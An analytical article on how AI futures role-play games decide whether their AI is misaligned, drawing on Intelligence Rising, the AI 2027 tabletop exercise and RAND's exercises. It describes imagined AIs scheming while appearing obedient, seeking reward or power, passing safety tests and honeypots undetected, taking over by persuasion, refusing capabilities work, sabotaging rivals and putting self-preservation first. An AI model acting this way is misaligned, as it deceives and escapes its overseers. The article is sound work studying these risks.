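# How AI Crisis Games Decide Whether Their AI Is Misaligned

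## What does it mean for a game to decide whether its AI is misaligned?

An AI futures game is a role-play or tabletop exercise in which people act as governments, AI companies and other institutions while artificial intelligence becomes very powerful. Each player has a role and some aims, and says what their institution does next. A facilitator runs the game, decides what the actions achieve and narrates events. Most sessions last three to five hours and cover anywhere from about a year to more than a decade of imagined time.

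AI crisis games descend from wargames, which Prussian officers developed in the late eighteenth century to teach strategy. Business, medicine and politics later adopted the method. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) argued that it suits AI because the outcome depends on many parties reacting to one another, nobody has a full list of the choices open to them, and everyone expects large changes. They also cited experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, in which people who acted out the parties to a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who tried to imagine themselves in the other side's place. Those experiments covered people dealing with one another, so they give little reason to think that a person playing a superhuman AI will predict what such an AI would do. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI in one game,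 wrote that his plans were probably all worse than what a real superintelligence could come up with.

People run these games to learn, to teach, or both. The designers of the game Intelligence Rising want officials, company staff and students to find radical change from AI more plausible, and they also study how those audiences think about it. The research organisation RAND runs the Day After AGI exercises to work out how the United States should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can do). When a game is meant to teach, players who watch an AI seize control of the world will draw some lesson from it, and whether that lesson is sound depends partly on whether the ending came from their own choices, a facilitator's opinion or a die roll.

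An AI system is aligned if it in fact pursues what the people responsible for it want it to pursue. A misaligned system pursues something else, which may overlap with human aims most of the time and conflict with them only when the stakes are high. It need not be malicious. Adler said the AI character he played was not evil, but if it had to choose between preserving itself and doing right by humanity, it was to preserve itself. Writers on these games often use "safety" to mean alignment, so a roll for an AI's safety is a roll for whether it is aligned. Alignment is always to somebody, so an AI that faithfully serves one government may be very unwelcome to another. Many games therefore have more than two possible results.

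### Two games

Intelligence Rising has the longest published record. It began in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, tried out a role-play about AI strategy. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, three people played and it "did not end well". For the next two years, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the game without fixed rules at over 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. Players picked their own roles and did whatever they could think of, and the facilitator determined the results, sometimes with a random number generator.

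In September 2019 a larger group met in Oxford for a five-day workshop and turned the role-play into a structured tabletop game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes its main parts. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. In an early version, these were the governments of the United States and China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years, and on it every team invents two policy actions and divides its AI research capacity among projects. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. The research projects are arranged on a technology tree, a chart that shows which advances must come before others. The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society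 as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Some forms of it are agents with goals of their own.

The designers moved the game online in the spring of 2020, simplified the tree and added conditions for winning and for collective loss. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours of play. This is the largest body of evidence on any game of this kind. They admit its obvious weakness, which is that the three people who remember the games also designed them, ran them and wrote the paper. Written reports exist for 17 of the 43 games.

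The other game comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI. The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. *AI 2027* reports that approximately 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario. The project's *About Us* page reports over 30 runs, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game takes four hours and 8 to 14 people.

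Play starts in the scenario's April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human, and China has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs its own copy. The organisers chose that point because they regard it as the last moment in their story that is close to a robust prediction. The players decide what happens next, and one of them, the AI player, acts as the AI system or systems. In Intelligence Rising, the teams build the AI and none of them plays it.

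The starting point and details vary by session. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* (Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance), the announcement for one session, sets the start in January 2028, with turns of about 30 minutes that each cover one to three months. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is truly uncertain. Another group ran the exercise once unchanged to learn how it worked, then rewrote it around animal welfare, as it recounts in Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame*.

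No full rulebook for the AI Futures Project exercise seems to be public. One reader of *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the team's appeal for a developer, asked whether anybody had written up how the exercise worked, since the published summary held "precious little mechanical information". Outsiders therefore know how it handles alignment mainly from players, each of whom saw one or a few sessions.

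### Why a game needs an answer

A game designer cannot look up the aims of an AI system that does not exist yet, as they could look up the number of ships on each side of a naval blockade. Adler says he used dice in his session because the AI 2027 team, like many researchers, holds that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so whether the first powerful ones share human values might come down to luck.

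It is uncertain whether such an AI would be misaligned, but the AI player needs a definite aim to act on. Suppose that in the first round the company asks its new AI to help design a successor. An AI that shares the company's aims will help honestly, while one that puts its own survival first might help in a way that carries its own goals over into the successor. If the organisers don't tell the AI player which aims to play, the player will rely on a private hunch about how such systems turn out, and that hunch becomes an unwritten rule of the game.

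In Intelligence Rising, the question becomes pressing later and falls to the facilitator. No one plays the AI, so play can go on for hours without anyone knowing the AI's goals. But once a team deploys radically transformative AI, the facilitator has to say what happened to the world, which requires deciding whether the system was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the ending typically still requires a die roll even when a treaty to slow development has held and nobody has cheated.

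An exercise doesn't have to decide whether its AI is misaligned if it ends early enough. In RAND's exercises, participants act as a committee of the US National Security Council, are given a scenario with an acute crisis, and work towards a recommendation to the government. Such a game can end with the recommendation. No one then has to say whether the AI would later have turned on its makers, but the players also don't find out how their advice would have worked.

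### What is true and what the players believe

Here, true alignment means what the game's AI actually aims at, regardless of what the other players believe. Early role-plays already show how easily the two can differ. Avin and colleagues reproduce the closing bulletin of a game in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. According to the bulletin, by 2035 several sources had confirmed that AGI existed, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. Those percentages are the opinions of informants inside the story. The bulletin could not settle whether the AGI's aims suited humanity, or whether it had any aims at all, since the facilitator may not have chosen any.

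Players act on their beliefs about the AI, which may differ from the aims it actually acts on. A president may order the shutdown of an AI that would have served the country well, or a chief executive may hand a company's research over to an AI that is secretly working for itself. Both mistakes are only possible in a game where the truth about the AI is separate from what players believe. The distinction also splits safety work into two kinds. Work such as better training methods would change the AI's aims, while tests and audits would only change how much people know about the AI. A game may represent only one kind, and a team that pays for "safety" may not know which kind it is getting.

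### How, when and who

A statement such as "the dice decided in secret that the AI was misaligned" combines three design choices. The designer chooses whether the AI's alignment is set by someone's decision, by chance, or by chance with odds that the players can shift. The designer also chooses when the result becomes final, which could be before the first turn, when a team trains or deploys the system, or somewhere in between. The third choice is who knows the result during play, which could be everyone, the facilitator, the AI player, or nobody.

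Each can vary independently of the others, and the two games differ on more than one. In the AI Futures Project session that Adler describes, dice set the AI's values at the start. He knew them from then on, and his conduct could reveal them. In Intelligence Rising, the safety roll usually comes at the end, and until then neither the teams nor the facilitator knows whether the AI is safe, because that hasn't been decided. A team can improve its chances before the roll, but there is no misalignment for it to detect. Players in the middle of a turn may feel much the same uncertainty in both games, but interrogating the AI would make sense only in the AI Futures Project's game.

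Four rules are common in these games. Under fiat, the designer or facilitator chooses the AI's true alignment. In a secret draw, dice or cards determine it, often using a table of possible goals with odds attached, and only the AI player or the facilitator sees the result. Other games tie the odds to safety investment, which is the money, staff, computing power or time that players give to aligning the AI, so a team that invests more has better odds of an aligned AI. Under late reveal, the players learn the true alignment only at or near the end.

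Fiat is easy to overlook because it can be part of the premise. In The Treacherous Turn, a published role-playing game, the players jointly portray an AGI. The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* describes an introductory scenario in which their character, written by the author, is a game-playing AGI thrown into an unfamiliar kind of game. Designers can also limit how well the AI can be aligned without deciding its aims. In a simulation by Contrary Research, a role card gives the leading AI company an alignment problem that it cannot fully solve, which limits from the start what any amount of safety spending can achieve.

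Fiat, the secret draw and odds tied to safety investment determine whether the AI is misaligned, while late reveal determines who knows this and for how long, so it can be combined with any of them. A facilitator can decide beforehand that the AI is misaligned and reveal this after the last turn. The AI player can draw a goal at the start and keep it secret for four hours. Or the facilitator can make a secret roll at deployment, with odds based on the teams' safety spending, and go on describing the AI as helpful for two more turns, since a misaligned AI trying to avoid being switched off would have reason to seem helpful. In the unstructured games of 2017 to 2019, Avin and colleagues disclosed any hidden state of the world in a discussion right after play, when participants could also object to how the facilitator had resolved their actions.

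## What can the AI turn out to be besides aligned or misaligned?

Whether a facilitator, a die or a safety budget decides what the AI is, the designer first has to list the possibilities. That list can have a single entry, as in the simulation by Contrary Research. Its players receive a timeline in which, in late 2027, people discover that the most advanced AI is scheming against its creators while appearing to obey them. Players can try to change what happens, but the timeline has no version in which that AI is trustworthy.

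Classifying an AI only as safe or unsafe leaves out how people use it. One session of Intelligence Rising, as its facilitator and players described it afterwards, ended with the China team ahead. China chose to build comprehensive AI services, a collection of specialised AI tools rather than a single agent with its own goals, and to spend years checking them before full deployment. The facilitator rolled a ten-sided die, and the AI was safe. China then used it to cement communist rule over the world, with the United States near collapse.

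Two options, aligned and misaligned, are often enough when nobody plays the AI, since the facilitator can make up the details of a disaster. Whoever plays the AI needs to know what it wants, and "misaligned" rules out only one set of aims. An AI that wants high marks from its graders and an AI that wants to own every data centre are both misaligned, but they would act quite differently on the first turn.

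A designer who wants to allow for partial success can use a scale. After trying out The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 players, one game designer sketched a successor in which each new model earns money for its lab but may turn out to be dangerous. The possibilities range from a model that finds 400 unknown security holes in one company's software to a model that turns everyone into paperclips (the stock example of an AI with a trivial goal and no regard for people). A scale that includes both models mixes abilities with goals. A perfectly obedient AI could be powerful enough to find those security holes, and it would then count as somewhat misaligned.

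Even a scale that measures only alignment is ambiguous. A score of 70 out of 100 could mean that the AI behaves well in 70% of situations, that it shares most human aims but not all, or that it has a 70% chance of being entirely trustworthy. A president should want to know which. If the AI fails in particular situations, it may help to find out what they are and keep the AI out of them. If the score is the chance that the AI is entirely trustworthy, the only way to avoid the risk is not to use the AI.

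A goal table can give one AI several aims at once, and players say the AI Futures Project's exercise does this. Adler's self-preserving AI had a mixture of aims.

### The goals in the AI 2027 forecast

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) contains the closest public equivalent to the exercise's goal table. Kokotajlo, the head of the AI Futures Project, drew up this list of possible goals when the team had to choose goals for the AIs in its scenario. The list concerns Agent-3, an AI that does the work of human research engineers ten times faster and more cheaply, with 200,000 copies running inside the company that trains it. The company gives Agent-3 tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Other AIs do much of the scoring. About 95% of the research effort goes into making Agent-3 more capable. A written document, the Spec, sets out how Agent-3 should behave,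 but it matters for only a small portion of the training tasks.

To see how the entries would differ in a game, suppose the chief executive orders the AI to finish its successor within a month and to write the government a report calling the successor safe, even though the test results are mixed.

An AI that follows the written specification does so literally, even where its writers meant something else or the graders reward something else. If the Spec requires honesty, the AI reports the mixed results. Players who have read the Spec can largely predict this AI, but they will find gaps, such as whether honesty forbids white lies or true statements that mislead. Kokotajlo's main doubt about this entry is that if obeying the Spec sometimes lowers the AI's score, training should keep adjusting the AI until it stops obeying in those cases.

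When the Spec conflicts with what its developers meant, an AI with the goals they intended follows what they meant. It would ask what the company hopes for from the successor rather than just follow the order. The AI player then has to decide who "the company" is. Hundreds of people work on the project, and in a game the chief executive and the head of safety may be at the same table and disagree. Kokotajlo also points out that an AI can understand intentions without adopting them, much as people often know exactly what their parents or bosses want and do something else.

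The next possibility on Kokotajlo's list is an AI that follows an unintended version of the Spec or of the developers' intentions. Graders can check whether an AI finished a task much more easily than whether it was honest about it, so training may make the AI helpful without making it honest. In the example, the report might contain only true sentences and still mislead the government, because the AI has learned a loose meaning of "honest". Kokotajlo also imagines a Spec that tells the AI to act in humanity's best interests. If the AI concludes that slower progress would be better for humanity, it loses time on its tasks, and the staff probably treat its complaints as a bug and keep training. Training therefore favours an AI that believes the company's race is good for humanity. Other players would have trouble exposing such an AI by questioning it, because it believes that it is aligned.

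An AI that wants reward writes whichever report its grader will score highest. Kokotajlo distinguishes an AI that wants the score itself, and might edit the code that produces it, from an AI that does whatever would have scored well in training, even after the scoring has stopped. In a game, the first has a reason to seize the computers that do the grading. The second might be a tolerable employee as long as its old graders would have punished the worst behaviour. The argument for expecting a reward-seeking AI is that, once an AI is clever enough to understand its own training, trying to score well is the best way to score well. Against this, Kokotajlo notes that few people live for their brain's reward signal, with drug addicts as the nearest exception. A competent safety team could also test for such an AI with a honeypot, a planted temptation that gives a high score for obviously breaking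 the Spec.

Proxies are goals that went along with high scores in training but don't in other situations. Researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always with the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. Some proxies help with almost any task, such as knowledge, resources and power, and an AI could come to want these for their own sake. It would write whichever report won it more computers and less supervision. Most people picture this kind of AI when they imagine a takeover, but a player who gets "proxy" from a goal table still has to choose which proxy the AI wants. Another of Kokotajlo's examples is an AI trained on video games that gets distracted from its work by any score counter on its screen, which probably wouldn't lead to a takeover.

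The last entry, "other", covers all remaining possibilities and gives the AI player the most freedom and the least guidance. The AI may have picked up its character from science fiction, reasoned its way to its own morality, converged on an objective morality if there is one, or settled on whatever simple goal made it try hard in training. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary experiment in which training a model on documents about AIs cheating for reward made it more likely to cheat. In the example, an AI with its own moral convictions might send the raw test results to the press.

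Kokotajlo thinks a mixture of goals is likely and describes two kinds. In a weighted compromise, the AI always cares about several goals and trades them off, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, it pursues different goals in different circumstances, like a person who thinks only about their career until they pass a drowning child. Adler's character is closest to the if-else kind, since other players could have trusted it with a great deal as long as nobody threatened its existence. Players can bargain with a weighted AI, because more of one thing it wants makes up for less of another, but with an if-else AI they have to find out which circumstances change its goal.

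Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, each estimated how likely a given entry was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Several entries can feature prominently at once, so a column can add up to more than 100%.

| Entry | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of these | 70% | 40% | 50% |
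| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including power and resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The forecasters call themselves extremely uncertain, and their estimates for reward run from 5% to 50%. They agree most about if-else compromises. The entries in a column overlap, so a designer can't turn the column into a single die roll and would have to settle each entry separately or write out the combinations.

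The AI's goals may also change during a game. In the scenario, Agent-3 has a badly distorted version of the Spec, and further training distorts the goals of its successor, Agent-4, into proxies. Both pretend to follow the Spec. Kokotajlo adds that an AI's goals may be stable only in situations like those in its training, and that elsewhere it may act unpredictably but still very competently. Crisis games consist largely of situations that nobody trained an AI for, so an AI player who does something out of character may be playing the role well.

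### Mixed goals in play

In "Optimal China", a variant of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the AI player drew the AI's goals from a distribution that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. The Chinese government in this variant was competent and very worried about AI, and would not accept a high risk of extinction or American dominance. The other players acted as they expected the real institutions to act. These details come from a participant's account of the session.

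This AI wanted power very much but would not break certain ethical rules to get it. The American labs' safety tests missed the problem because they looked mainly for flagrant misconduct, which the AI would not have committed. Kokotajlo separates goals, which are mostly about consequences, from principles, which are about the actions themselves, such as honesty or keeping promises. In those terms, the labs had tested the AI's principles and learned almost nothing about its goals. A honeypot would also have failed, because the AI would have sincerely refused the bait.

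The AIs won easily. The participant concluded that AIs can effectively take over by persuasion early, when they are very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. By then, everyone who matters has to rely on AI advisers, and the AIs can exploit any conflict among humans. An AI that follows its Spec and accepts correction may still escape its restraints by influencing people until they rewrite the Spec to match its values. The participant was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as they are in these games, and knew of no good tests for persuasion or power-seeking, because realistic test settings are hard to build. The participant had also played a variant in which the United States was the worried and competent government. People won that game easily by pausing AI development, so the outcome depended on much more than the AI's goals.

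This AI also had the goal of following its specification, and the group used OpenAI's real specification as a reference. They read it as putting principles such as human rights first, followed by the system prompt, which is the standing instructions an operator gives a model before anyone else talks to it. When people fought for power inside an American lab, it began to matter who was physically at the computers writing that prompt.

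Participants briefly described another session in which the AI started with a mix of loyalty to its specification and short-sighted reward hacking (cheating to score well on the current task, without a longer-term plan). The Trump administration took over the American company. The AI did not trust its new bosses to share the aims in its specification, which included a flourishing human future, and it refused to work on capabilities until the company put people it trusted in charge. Meanwhile, the race with China continued, and the AI was willing to sabotage the Chinese side. One participant thought the session was unrealistic and the starting mix optimistic. This AI is hard to label as either aligned or misaligned, since it was faithful to its specification but disobeyed management and was inclined to cheat on tasks.

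Refusing to work is also weak evidence about an AI's goals. In another game, an aligned Western AI announced that it was holding back whenever its side tried to get more out of it. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned, but the AI player explained afterwards that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition. In a different game, every AI was misaligned, and all of them refused to build much stronger successors because they doubted they could control them.

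People who read about the refusing AIs disagreed over whether real ones would act that way. One objection was that a misaligned AI faces the same pressure as a human company: if it refuses, a competitor's AI may go ahead. A reply was that more capable AIs would see the danger more clearly than people do and would find it easier to coordinate on stopping. Someone else pointed out that refusing makes sense only if alignment is close to impossible. If alignment is just out of reach for people, a slightly smarter AI might solve it and build a successor that shares its own goals. So the AI player needs a view on how hard alignment is as well as a goal, and two players with the same goal but different views could make opposite choices about whether to refuse.

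### Several AIs

Giving "the AI" a goal assumes that there is only one, but a game can have several. In Intelligence Rising, teams often reach radically transformative AI at about the same time. In "Optimal China", the AI player ran AIs with different system prompts, and these AIs often came into conflict.

A reader of the "Optimal China" account thought that one to four AIs with different prompts were far too few. Today, many of an AI's goals come from its system prompt and the software around it. The reader expected this to continue, with the specification serving mainly to limit the goals the prompt can set. There would then be thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with different goals, even if they were copies of one model.

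One of the game's organisers replied that what counts is who holds the computing power. Nearly all the AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt and worked towards the company's goals. They made up 20% of the world's AI population at the start of the game and a little over 50% at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The organiser therefore thought it reasonable to model one to four factions, plus many minor AIs that can cause trouble and give warnings. In one phase of the game, the public could use the most advanced models. The public's AIs did not change the outcome, but the organiser thought they could have if a pause had happened.

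The reply is a good defence of having few factions, given how the game distributes computing power. But the 90% figure comes from the game itself. If cheap, capable models spread widely, there is less reason to have only a handful of factions or to give all of a company's AIs one set of goals. The reader's picture would also need a different goal table, with one entry for the limits that all copies of a model share and another for what each operator tells its copies to do.

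Several AIs can also cause harm together even when each would pass as aligned on its own. The project description *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* cites an argument by Carichon and colleagues that well-aligned agents, under competitive or cooperative pressure, can develop harmful group behaviour that tests of single agents would not detect. The obvious example for a crisis game is two loyal AIs serving governments hostile to each other. A facilitator who marks both as aligned still has to decide what happens when they interact.

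### Misuse

Three players in The Endgame formed a faction called "The AI". One attendee at a Berkeley playtest reported that players were unsure whether this faction stood for a superintelligence acting on its own or for hostile people using powerful models whose safeguards they had broken. The attendee, who also sketched a successor to the game, wanted the rules to separate the two. The players representing the public would control hackers who seize an advanced model, and the AI players would control only what the AI does on its own.

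When people misuse an AI, it does what its user wants, and the user wants something harmful. A more obedient AI makes this worse, so players should spend on security, limiting access, or training the AI to refuse. When an AI is misaligned, restricting who uses it does not remove the danger, because the AI itself has the harmful aim. If the facilitator blames every disaster on "the AI", players can't tell which precaution failed.

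Some cases fall in between. In the fight over the American lab in "Optimal China", an AI that obeyed whoever wrote its system prompt could have served a usurper while following its specification exactly. Whether that counts as misuse depends on who had the right to run the lab, which no entry on a table of AI goals can determine.

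## What happens when the designer or facilitator simply decides?

A designer can decide while writing the game that the AI is misaligned, or a facilitator can decide it during a session. Both count as fiat because chance plays no part. If the designer decides, every group meets the same AI, and anyone with the materials can see what the designer assumed. A facilitator decides under time pressure, after hours of watching the players, and may leave no written reasons.

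### Games that start with a misaligned AI

In *The Treacherous Turn*, the players jointly portray an AGI that is misaligned from the start, and a game master plays the people who oppose it. The game is open source, so anybody can read its rules, which is rare among AI futures games. *Two AI risk related game design ideas* had earlier proposed a game in which the players would be the AI, in the hope that such games would make people more aware of AI risk and better prepared for it.

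In the introductory scenario, *A Game Called Reality*, a game-playing AGI tries to score as many points as it can, and it earns them for expressions of human happiness. In the playtest version, described in *AI takeover tabletop RPG*, the AI works in a nursing home, has noticed an enormous game world outside, and is looking for a way onto the internet so that it can explore. The AI has no malice towards anyone, but the designers gave it a proxy, in the terms of Kokotajlo's list. The people who installed it presumably wanted happy residents, but because it scores expressions of happiness, it could earn the same point by tricking a resident into grinning as by making one laugh at a joke.

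The designers fixed what the AI wants but let the players decide how far it will go. A cautious group could spend the evening telling jokes to the residents. The scenario notes encourage bolder play by describing the tone as low-stakes and fairly lighthearted and offering rewards for outlandish plans. The AI starts in confinement and has no digital skills, although many of the obstacles are digital.

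Everyone at the table knows the AI is misaligned, and the game master plays all the characters who don't. A session can therefore let players practice planning as an AI with a bad goal, but it can't show whether a group of human players would have caught that AI in time.

Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim* has five teams, which play the US government, China, the leading AI company, a safety-focused rival, and a coalition of European and allied regulators. Nobody plays the AI whose alignment is in question. Over six rounds, from mid-2026 to mid-2028, the teams negotiate and then secretly submit up to three actions each, and an AI game master decides what happens. Contrary Research tells players that there are "no dice" and that results depend on strategy, negotiation and foresight.

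The scheming AI in the simulation's timeline reflects two decisions, that it schemes and that people find out. The second is more optimistic, because an AI that can scheme while looking obedient might have kept doing so. In one ending of *AI 2027*, which inspired the simulation, the leading company also learns that its best model is misaligned and then shuts it down, according to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). To study the harder case, a designer could decide that the AI is misaligned and leave it to the players to find out.

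It is also unclear how much of the timeline players can change, so a team that spends its first round on alignment can't tell whether it might prevent the scheming or only prepare for it. The AI game master has to decide during play whether the scheming the designer set in advance can be prevented, and the published rules contain no standard for that decision.

### RAND's exercises: open at first, then stated

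RAND's exercises last two hours and have two turns. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario that opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The briefing deliberately doesn't identify the attacker, because one of the decisions players face in that turn is how to act without knowing whom to blame.

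Participants suspected the Chinese government, terrorists or a rogue AI, and their advice depended heavily on which one was responsible. If it was China, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, including steps to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread. They thought it would be very hard to do both. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

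In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The designers wrote this answer in advance and gave it to every group, but each group had to work without it for the first half of the exercise.

The designers did not decide what the agents want. The agents have no known motives and don't communicate, so participants had to guess at their psychology. Participants also wanted a way to find out where such agents came from and whether an attack like this was an accident. Nearly every kind of misaligned AI on Kokotajlo's list would fit the briefing. The designers could leave the motive unspecified because the exercise ended with advice to the president. All four groups wanted to strike back at the agents, and if the agents had responded in a third turn, somebody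 would have had to give them a goal.

Elsewhere in the series, RAND's designers chose other causes for the crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios. In the Two Moonshots scenario he describes, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, an American company claims to have it already, and no AI misbehaves. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about the accidental release of a virus that people had used AI to design. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises that used the method with officials in Germany, the Netherlands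 and France, who faced criminals exploiting a fictional government-backed model named FlowGPT.

RAND thus handles its uncertainty about what will go wrong by writing several scenarios and deciding the cause in each. The collection covers misuse, accidents and loss of control, but it doesn't show how likely each is. Ten exercises on an engineered virus and four on rogue agents, for example, don't mean that RAND thinks the virus is two and a half times as likely.

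### When the facilitator rules during play

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running Intelligence Rising takes a good deal of on-the-spot judgement, for example in deciding how safe an advanced AI system is. They say its facilitators differed slightly in how they ran it, but don't describe the differences. They also say the facilitators shared lessons with each other, which probably brought their habits closer together.

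The paper gives more detail about the safety roll at the end. If several teams deploy radically transformative AI on the final turn, each team rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any system proves unsafe. In almost all games, the facilitator first asked the deploying team whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever chose to. The facilitators therefore usually let a die decide whether an AI was safe, but someone still had to choose which numbers counted as safe, and the paper's main text gives no rule for that.

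Their other example, nationalising a company, shows how a facilitator's opinion can affect the odds of a dice roll. When the American government team tries to take over an AI company, facilitators require extra checks, perhaps one for opposition in Congress or one for the company's lawsuits. Nationalising a company is easier for the Chinese team. The facilitators believe that American institutions would resist, so they give the American players worse odds. The belief may well be sound, but players can't overcome it by playing better.

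Safety could work the same way. Suppose a team has finished most of the available safety research and is about to deploy its AI. A facilitator who thinks alignment is very hard might call the AI safe only on a 9 or 10 on a ten-sided die, a 20% chance. A more optimistic one might accept a 4 or higher, a 70% chance. If the team rolls a 6, the first facilitator would narrate a catastrophe and the second a success, even though the team had made the same choices. The paper doesn't show that the real facilitators ever differed this much.

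A ruling on something other than safety can matter as much as a ruling on safety. The facilitator can introduce a research breakthrough as an independent discovery, which may let several teams build radically transformative AI at once. If each system independently has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 70% with one team, 49% with two and about 34% with three. A facilitator who introduces the breakthrough to make the final turn livelier could therefore halve the chance of a good ending without considering alignment.

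To limit a facilitator's discretion, some wargame organisers appoint a white cell, one or more people who take part only as judges, particularly when players might distrust the facilitator. Others use a matrix game, in which a table structures the judgement of each action, for instance by the resources behind it. Either method would make safety rulings more consistent between sessions but not more accurate, because nobody on the white cell knows how hard alignment is either, and several judges who share an opinion will rule much as one would.

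### Why designers choose fiat

RAND's four Robot Insurgency groups differed a lot. Nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth were current or former government officials. Each group got almost the same scenario, with small changes as the researchers gained experience. All four tried to shut down machines that the agents might have infected, and all four said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital. These agreements are easier to interpret because the groups faced the same threat than they would be if one group had met a hostile AI and another a helpful one.

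Deciding by fiat also saves time. If RAND had tossed a coin to decide whether the attackers were rogue agents, it could have expected only two of its four sessions to be about them, with a one in sixteen chance of none. Such sessions are hard to arrange. RAND booked dates only when it was confident of getting at least ten suitable people, and some of its participants had been deputy secretaries of government departments. In Contrary Research's game, each round lasts six and a half minutes, with 30 seconds for a briefing and two minutes each for open debate, private talks and submitting actions. Players can't seriously investigate an AI's loyalty in that time, so it makes sense to tell them about the scheming.

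When designers fix the culprit, they can vary other conditions and compare how participants respond. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which participants can trace the attack quickly, or in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If those groups respond differently, that change is a plausible reason. The evidence would still be weak with a handful of sessions of about a dozen people each.

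Another advantage is that the designer doesn't have to name a probability. Smith and colleagues chose to focus on loss of control because the potential harm is very large, although they say it is unclear what form the risk would take. A reader who puts the chance of such an event at 2% can accept that reasoning as easily as one who puts it at 60%. A designer who uses dice has to choose a probability, and the players may spend the session arguing about it.

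Removing luck appeals to players because those who lose the world to a bad roll may have done everything right. Contrary Research's promise that its game has no luck is harder to accept. Its AI game master decides what every action achieves, and a language model may judge the same set of actions differently on two occasions. Players would find it hard to tell this variation from a die roll.

### What fiat builds in

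A game that starts with a scheming AI can't be evidence that real AIs will scheme. Designers also build in conclusions through smaller, less obvious choices. Many of RAND's participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent, because the agents in the scenario had spread so far. The designers chose that scale, and the same officials would probably have been more hopeful if the agents had reached three data centres instead of systems all over the world. Their pessimism applies to an outbreak of that size, and the exercise gives no reason to think a real one would be as large.

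Players may also know or guess whether the AI is misaligned. Anyone who reads Contrary Research's page before playing knows that the leading AI will betray its makers, and the leading company's goals include not building something it can't control. Such a player has little reason to trust the AI, so the game can't show how convincing an apparently obedient AI would be. The answer is less obvious in RAND's first turn, where participants disagreed about who was responsible. But people at an exercise about the day after AGI have some reason to suspect an AI, and a participant who had heard the scenario's name would have more.

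A designer could fix much of this with little extra work by writing two second turns for the same opening, one in which the attackers are rogue agents and another in which a foreign government carried out the attack and let an AI take the blame. The designer would choose one for each session beforehand and tell nobody. This would still be fiat, but players could no longer infer the attacker from the game's premise. The drawback is that some sessions would be spent on the foreign government version, losing part of the time that fiat saves.

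Facilitators who also designed the game have other biases, but ruling during play can add one. By the time a facilitator judges whether the AI is safe, they know which teams kept their promises and which cheated, and they may unintentionally favor the team that behaved well. Players would then learn that good conduct itself produces aligned AI. In reality, a treaty can make an AI safer only through its effects, such as giving engineers more time or stopping a rival from rushing, and even then the engineers might fail. A facilitator can take this into account, but players won't know whether the facilitator has.

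### "If the AI is misaligned, what then?"

Defenders of prewritten scenarios can reply that the premise was never meant as a forecast. Girven describes RAND's aim as "not prediction but preparedness". In Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, an OpenAI spokesperson similarly says that the scenarios in the company's internal exercises are "not treated as inevitable" and help it prepare. On this view, the game explores only what happens if the AI is misaligned, and it is no more evidence of how likely that is than a fire drill is of how often buildings burn.

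This reply works well for much of what RAND found. Participants wanted a back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, set up before any crisis. Someone who thinks such a crisis is unlikely can still agree that the channel would help if one happened and would take little to set up. But for three reasons, the reply applies to less of what RAND found than it seems to.

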